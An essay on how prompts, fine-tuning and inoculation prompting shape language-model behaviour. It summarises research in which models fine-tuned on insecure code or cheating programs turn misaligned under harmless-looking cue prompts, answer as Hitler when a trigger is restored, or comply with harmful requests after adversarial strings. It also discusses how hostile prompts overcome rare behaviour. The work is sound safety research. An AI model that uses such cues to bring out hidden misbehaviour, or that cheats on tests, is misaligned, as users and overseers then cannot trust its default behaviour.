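In 2021, a prompt alone could turn a base model into a simple assistant. *The persona selection model* describes how Askell and colleagues put fourteen example conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, which made a helpful answer the most probable continuation. Developers now train models to behave as assistants, and companies that deploy them add a system prompt with rules for their own service. Training changes the model's weights and so affects every conversation, while a system prompt only adds text to the start of one.

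### System prompts in the three versions

In version A of the help-desk model, a polite system prompt is evidence for the polite mode, and a user can outweigh it with enough insults. In version C, the effect also wears off by itself. A long run of pleasantries lowers the chance that the rude mode produces the reply's first sentence from 1% to 0.23%, but on average the chance rises to 0.5% by the third sentence and 0.9% by the eleventh. One more pleasantry at that point lowers it to about 0.3%. Since no prompt can push the chance below 0.2%, the operator of version C gains more from regular reminders than from a longer system prompt.

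Version B's reply doesn't depend on the system prompt or on what the customer writes. Insults and other hostile prompts therefore can't change the reply, but Version B also can't answer questions.

A model that counts all text at half strength has a milder form of the same problem. It discounts the user's insults and the operator's pleasantries equally, so five insults still outweigh ten pleasantries. Discounting all text protects the model's trained default behaviour, but it doesn't help an operator whose rules differ from that default.

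### What each method changes

A developer could change version A by lowering the prior weight of the rude mode, weakening the effect of evidence, letting the modes switch, or changing what the rude mode writes. The table gives the chance that the model's next sentence is "Work it out yourself." after a prompt made up of copies of that sentence.

| Change to version A | No insults in the prompt | Three insults | Ten insults | Twenty sentences further on |
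|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Prior weight of the rude mode a thousand times smaller | 1.0% | 28% | 50% | 50% |
| Every sentence counts at half strength | 1.5% | 39% | 50% | 50% |
| Modes switch at version C's rates | 1.5% | 40% | 40% | 1.9% |
| Rude mode writes the insult 5% of the time, not 50% | 1.0% | 3.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Pleasantries account for the difference in the last row. If the prior weight is smaller or the evidence is weaker, the user only has to write more. But changing the switching rates or the content of the rude mode limits what any prompt can achieve.

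Real training methods don't each correspond to a single row. Fine-tuning on polite replies should lower the prior weight of rudeness, but it may also change what the model writes once it is rude. *The persona selection model* discusses the view that fine-tuning only reweights characters, because each training example raises the weight of those likely to have written it, but treats this view as somewhat too strong. For example, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have learned from scratch how to solve them. Training a model to correct itself partway through an answer instead raises q, a switching rate.

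Training a model to rank instructions by source changes how it responds to evidence in only some of the text. If the operator's sentences count fully and the user's count a tenth as much, four rude sentences from the user, each with a ratio of ten, raise the rude mode from 1% to only 2.5%, and the user needs forty to reach 99%. The operator's rules keep their full strength, unlike in the half-strength model. But the user's reasonable requests would also count a tenth as much, unless the model can tell which requests conflict with the operator's rules. The models that Geng and colleagues tested in 2025 could not do this reliably.

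According to the equation from Bigelow and colleagues, activation steering adds a roughly constant amount to the log odds, so enough text can outweigh it. Unlike a system prompt, steering can be applied at every token, so its effect should not fade as the conversation grows. Steering can also change how a model responds to evidence. Minder and colleagues used it to switch a model between using the facts in its prompt and the facts in its memory.

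### Rare by default, common on cue

Testing a model without a special prompt measures only its default behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed how misleading this can be. The paper studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

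Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly. Even with 90% insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and about 2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. When they added a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. For GPT-4o, this harmless formatting request multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by more than 80.

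Training on the helpful conversations afterwards worked much better than mixing them in. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt. That was still about ten times the rate without the prompt, and the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. So further training can weaken the response to a cue as well as improve the default behaviour, but finding no misaligned answers to ordinary questions doesn't show that the response to the cue has weakened.

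Good behaviour can depend on cues too. In an example from *The persona selection model*, Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting. It continued the text as if it were part of a data file instead of writing the poem. The helpful assistant that training produced appears mainly when the text looks like a conversation with an assistant.

### Inoculation prompting

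Training data sometimes teaches a model something unwanted along with something useful. Inoculation prompting deals with this by adding an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "You always speak in Spanish". The developer fine-tunes as usual and removes the instruction afterwards.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then used Spanish for about 60% of its answers to unrelated questions. When they put an instruction about Spanish before only the Spanish training examples, the resulting model reliably answered in French.

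They also used the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on three data sets that cause emergent misalignment. Misaligned answers to general questions became much rarer, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code. The prompt also made misaligned answers rarer for the one data set that contained nothing harmful, only unpopular tastes in art and music.

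The odds rule suggests why this might work. In a training example, an insult that is 50 times as probable under the rude mode as under the polite mode is strong evidence for the rude mode. But if the example begins with "Reply rudely", a polite mode that follows instructions would write the insult too, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Training on the example should then do little to make rudeness more common in general. *The persona selection model* gives much the same explanation. Tan and colleagues say that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so there is less need for training to change the model's behaviour everywhere.

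Both accounts predict that an instruction should inoculate better if it brings out more of the behaviour before training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper on the same idea, tested this with up to about twenty instructions per task. The correlation between how much an instruction brought out the behaviour and how well it inoculated was 0.57 for cheating on coding tests, 0.57 for agreeing with a user's wrong answers, 0.69 for abusive replies on Reddit and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. The comparison was impossible in a fifth case because the base model didn't follow the instructions at all.

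The correlations leave a lot unexplained, though. One prompt in the coding task, which contained an example of cheating instead of an instruction, brought out no cheating before fine-tuning but still inoculated well. In the task with wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". The inoculation prompts in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also often failed to bring out bad advice or broader misalignment before fine-tuning, perhaps because the model refused.

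Inoculation can work well even on very bad data. Wichers and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen 2 7B, only on cheating programs, which passed the one test shown but failed others. With two of the four inoculation instructions, the model wrote more correct programs than before training. However, two of the six models they tested became more likely to misbehave when prompted to.

### What brings the behaviour back

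An inoculated model is trained on many examples of the unwanted behaviour, all following the same instruction. These examples fit the rule "misbehave after this instruction" at least as well as the rule "always misbehave". This suggests the model should behave well by default and badly after the instruction, which is roughly what happens, although other prompts can also trigger the bad behaviour.

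Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a data set that teaches GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question asks for a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler's name in 31% of its answers to a question in that format. They then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Tested without a system prompt, four of the ten never gave the name and three gave it at most 1% of the time. (Inoculation failed in one model, which the researchers left out of the later tests.)

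When the inoculation prompt was restored, the models gave Hitler's name nearly 100% of the time, far more often than models trained without inoculation. They also gave it at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across models that differed only in the random seed used in training.

Inoculation had a weaker effect on general behaviour. Misaligned answers fell from 11% to 6% with inoculation, but rose to 13% when the inoculation prompt was added back. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked better. It suppressed the name in every training run, and only very similar wording brought the name back.

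Training a model on text it wrote itself seems to help as well. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately false trivia answers, it gave misaligned answers to general questions 11.6% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. It no longer gave any misaligned answers under harmless or opposite prompts. This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own output. However, Qwen3-32B benefited little.

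*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to predict which prompts are dangerous, across a range of system prompts. The first uses a separate text model to measure how closely a prompt's wording and meaning resemble those of the inoculation prompt. The second measures how similar the fine-tuned model's internal state just before it answers is to its average state on the inoculated training examples.

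| Unwanted behaviour and model | Rank correlation, similarity of text | Rank correlation, similarity of internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Misalignment, Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Writing in capitals, Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.24 | 0.90 |
| Writing in capitals, Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.19 | 0.92 |

The internal comparison has an advantage because the researchers chose the layer where it predicted best. Still, the gap for capital letters is very large, and someone reading the prompts would presumably have missed many of the effective ones.

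In the 7B model, misaligned answers rose from 1.2% with no system prompt to 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. Because that prompt explicitly calls for malice, some of the increase may just be the model following instructions. Dubiński and colleagues give clearer evidence that a prompt can trigger misbehaviour without calling for it. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with inoculation misbehaved when prompted to be truthful or direct, but the same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

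Variations on the method have had the same problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) ties bad behaviour to an invented word that marks a kind of quarantine. The behaviour often still appeared when the inoculation prompt was negated or the word was replaced with ordinary English synonyms. According to *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), a fixed training prompt can make wanted traits depend on the prompt too. It proposes inoculating only some of the examples, so that the clean ones teach the wanted behaviour without the prompt.

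### What a prefix can and cannot do

No prompt can change how often version A gives the opening hours, because both modes do so 40% of the time. Raising the rate to 90% requires changing the modes themselves. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach the same general conclusion for networks that predict by Bayes' rule. Even the best possible prompt only conditions such a network on more text, and some tasks require changing the weights.

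A transformer's design imposes another limit. An attention component takes a weighted average of vectors that carry information from earlier words, and the weights, or shares of attention, add up to 1. Call its output $o$. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) gives the formula for this output once a prefix comes before the text, and it rearranges to

$$o' = (1-\lambda)\,o + \lambda\,b$$

where λ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix and $b$ is the weighted average of the prefix's own vectors. If the component gave 60% of its attention to "refund" and 20% to "receipt", a prefix that takes half of the attention leaves them with 30% and 10%. The ratio is still three to one. The prefix can add information and drown out the text, but it can't make this component attend more to "receipt" than to "refund".

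That limit holds strictly only in the first layer. Later layers work on representations of "refund" and "receipt" that already contain information from the prefix, so the ratio can change there by an amount that depends on the weights. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* cites a 2023 paper by Petrov and colleagues for the view that a tuned prefix mainly draws on a mix of tasks the model has already learned.

Other work seems to contradict this. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, for any chosen level of error, one can build a transformer that approximates any function in a very broad class when given a suitable prefix, with its weights fixed. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a later survey, reports that a single attention head can be enough.

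The results are consistent because they concern different models. In the universality proofs, the mathematician picks weights that make the model work rather like a general-purpose computer, with the prefix as its program. The proofs don't imply that training on ordinary text produces such weights, as *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) points out about the earlier results. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* itself identifies tasks that prefixes cannot achieve in weaker transformers.

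A universal prefix may also be impractical. Under the guarantee in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), the prefix grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. And the prefixes in these proofs are generally lists of freely chosen numbers, whereas a user has to type words. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method of tuning such numbers, ranks written prompts as less expressive than tuned numbers, whether those are at the model's input or in every layer.

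A proof that some transformer can do anything with the right prefix doesn't show that a user can make a particular chatbot do anything. Developers still have reason to worry about prompts, because most of the behaviour that concerns them is already in the model.

### Is the weakness built in?

Wolf and colleagues conclude that making a behaviour rare is not enough to protect a model from hostile prompts. Their critics are right that the proof depends on a bad mode that lasts for the whole text.

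The inoculation experiments nevertheless support much of what Wolf and colleagues concluded, though for a different reason. A model that almost never gave Hitler's name by default gave it nearly every time after one sentence of instruction. A rule that depends on a cue is enough to produce this, without an always-bad component. A low default rate is therefore weak evidence of safety, whether or not the model is a mixture. The remaining criticism is that the theorem doesn't predict how much a particular model's behaviour will change, so that has to be measured.

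Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, argues that the ability to learn a task from a prompt, which makes language models useful, also lets them learn from prompts meant to cause harm. Millière concludes that developers cannot fully fix this weakness without severely reducing what models can do. Developers could rank harmlessness above helpfulness, but Millière thinks that ranking is surprisingly hard to enforce.

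Version B is an extreme case of this trade-off. A useful model could keep the odds of one harmful behaviour fixed while the rest of its reply depends on the prompt. *The persona selection model* reports an example close to this. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the opening of a document on how to make a biological weapon, without the format of a conversation, it always changed the subject. The model is otherwise very flexible, so fixed odds for one behaviour can coexist with flexibility in others to some extent.

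Millière could fairly answer that this was a plain request. The model has to use the context to recognise dangerous content, so a prompt that disguises the content might still get through. Whether a model can be flexible and also recognise every disguise is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between behaviours, since tone is easier to recognise than harmful intent.

According to the persona selection model, prompts and training can undo each other's effects because both act on the same representations of characters. Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that largely controls emergent misalignment and is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Others found directions for traits such as flattery, and training data, system prompts and examples can all shift a model along them. Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis already exists in base models,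 before any training as an assistant.

Keeping the assistant persona in place may not be enough to control a model, because the persona may not explain all of its behaviour. The post explicitly leaves this open, but some of its evidence suggests that other effects of training matter too. In one test, a user promised a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a very harmful one if it came up tails, but the message broke off before the result. Asked to continue the user's message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many such tests, its base model usually gave the two outcomes close to even odds. Training had therefore affected text that was not in the assistant's voice, and effects like this might survive a prompt that changes the persona.

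Other failures may not involve the persona. Automated searches have found strings of apparent nonsense that make models comply with harmful requests. The post suggests that such a string exploits a fault in how the model computes its reply, rather than serving as evidence of a more compliant character. If so, a better system prompt or a more stable persona would not help much. According to the post, its account could also become less complete as developers do more post-training, because a model may then learn behaviour that did not come from any character in its original training text.
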